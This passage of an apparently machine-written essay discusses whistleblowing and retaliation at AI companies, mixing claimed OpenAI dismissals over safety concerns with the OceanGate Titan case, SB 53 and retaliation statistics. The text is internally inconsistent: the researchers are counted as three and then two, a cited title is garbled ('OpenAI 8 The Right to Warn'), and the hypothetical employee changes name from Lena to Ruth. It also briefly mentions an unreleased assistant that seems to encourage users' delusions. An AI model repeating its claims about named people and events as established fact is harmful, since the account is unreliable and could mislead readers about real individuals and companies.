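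Nobody outside the company can yet say which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three shared or how it has treated other employees who made similar mistakes. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

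According to the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI's August reply to their earlier questions about the Hugging Face attack did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since METR published a report and newspapers obtained the employees' emails. But METR worked by agreement with OpenAI, and SB 53 would not protect the newspapers' sources for talking to the press.

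OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. In his account, which *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses, the company said it dismissed him for sharing a safety planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first and that sharing such drafts was normal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal. The two disputes show that OpenAI's safety staff and executives disagree about what employees may tell outsiders, though they don't prove that the company punishes critics. OpenAI could have reduced this disagreement by writing clearer rules after the first dispute.

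### When the right authority does nothing

Reporting to a permitted recipient doesn't guarantee a response. In January 2018 David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the American company OceanGate, gave his employer a written inspection report on Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible built to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He objected that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and wrote that the manufacturer would certify the viewport only to 1,300 metres, about a third of the depth of the wreck. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors to detect the sound of the hull beginning to fail, but Lochridge feared that they might give only milliseconds of warning.

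OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower cases, and OceanGate sued him for revealing confidential information. He settled with the company that November and dropped his complaint before the agency had finished its investigation. In June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive who had dismissed him.

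In August 2025 the US Coast Guard's investigators concluded that the disaster had been preventable. They found that OceanGate had used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage employees from raising safety concerns. They also criticised OSHA for handling Lochridge's complaint slowly and coordinating poorly with the Coast Guard, and called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

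In 2019, OceanGate found a crack in the hull that Lochridge had inspected. It replaced that hull, and the replacement later imploded. Lochridge had still been right about the type of danger, and the company's response to him probably made later employees less likely to insist on better checks of the new hull.

California's Attorney General could disappoint Lena, as OSHA disappointed Lochridge. With two weeks left before launch, even an official who took her seriously would first have to find someone who understands virology and AI models. LawAI recommends that the state build that expertise now. Doing so would probably improve safety as much as a larger fine for retaliation would.

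### Resigning in protest

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the leading AI companies were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. His warning was about the pace of the whole industry, not a particular launch.

Someone who resigns can criticise a company in public without fearing dismissal, and resigning shows that she is willing to give up her job for her beliefs. Coxon's resignation attracted attention at other companies too. Wang, then still at OpenAI, responded by posting about the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI. But an employee who leaves voluntarily usually gives up any claim that the company retaliated by dismissing her, and she must still keep its secrets, which often prevents her from revealing the facts that alarmed her.

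Resigning would be a poor way for Ruth to change a launch that is two weeks away. Only her company can run her test, and she would lose the chance to press for it or to hear the result. Resigning makes more sense if she has tried everything else and doesn't want to help sell the product.

### Protecting secrets without punishing warnings

Most warnings can leave out the trade secrets that a company is entitled to protect. Ruth could tell an outsider that the assistant seems to encourage delusions when it remembers earlier conversations, and that nobody has tested it over several months of use. She would reveal an unreleased feature and an embarrassing gap in testing, but nothing about how the model works.

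A company could write down in advance what employees may tell an outside evaluator, which messaging systems they should use and who can approve an exception within a day. Korbak and OpenAI might have had less to argue about if such rules had been clear. The company could also name one independent person outside it, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, to whom any employee may describe a danger in confidence. The Right to Warn signatories asked for something similar. This person would need authority to put questions to the board, because otherwise the concerns would go no further.

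SB 53 forbids frontier developers to enforce agreements that prevent protected disclosures, and Greenberg Traurig advises employers to check their contracts with outside service providers too. A 2016 federal law also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it offers little protection to someone in Ruth's position. A company could fill that gap by promising not to punish employees who go to the Attorney General in good faith about a serious danger, even if their reports don't meet SB 53's threshold. The company would take some risk, because the law doesn't require officials to keep a whistleblower's report confidential.

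Sometimes an employee who has raised a concern does break the rules. The company should be able to dismiss her, but the executive whose product she criticised should not make that decision. Someone independent could compare her case with similar breaches by people who never complained, and how the company treated them. The company should then give her its reasons in writing and tell her colleagues at least what kind of rule she broke, or they may assume she was dismissed for speaking up.

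### What retaliation does to later reports

It is hard to say how often companies retaliate. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, 44 per cent of employees who had reported misconduct at work said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 per cent said so in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have become so much more common in three years, so changes in the survey probably explain part of the increase. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as retaliation.

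The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. These employees had exposed fraud and been publicly named, so Ruth probably faces less risk if she raises a product concern internally.

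There is better evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American states, which raised their unemployment benefits at different times. When benefits rose, more employees complained to OSHA about unsafe workplaces. The workplaces had presumably not become more dangerous, so some employees must previously have kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs. Many AI researchers could easily find other work, but those with unvested shares, or a visa that depends on their employer, would still lose a lot if they were fired.

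One dismissal can also discourage employees who had no part in the dispute from raising concerns. The NRC treats such reluctance as a safety problem in itself. In 2016 it warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar nuclear plant no longer felt free to raise safety concerns. The three OpenAI researchers wrote that talk about their dismissals was making their former colleagues "afraid to speak", though they have an interest in saying so.

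A company that logs concerns could also check whether the number falls after a controversial dismissal. If employees usually raise about 20 concerns a quarter and raise only eight in the next one, chance alone would produce a number that low only about once in 500 quarters. There might be an innocent reason, such as fewer launches. If there isn't, the company should assume that about a dozen people noticed something that quarter and decided not to mention it.
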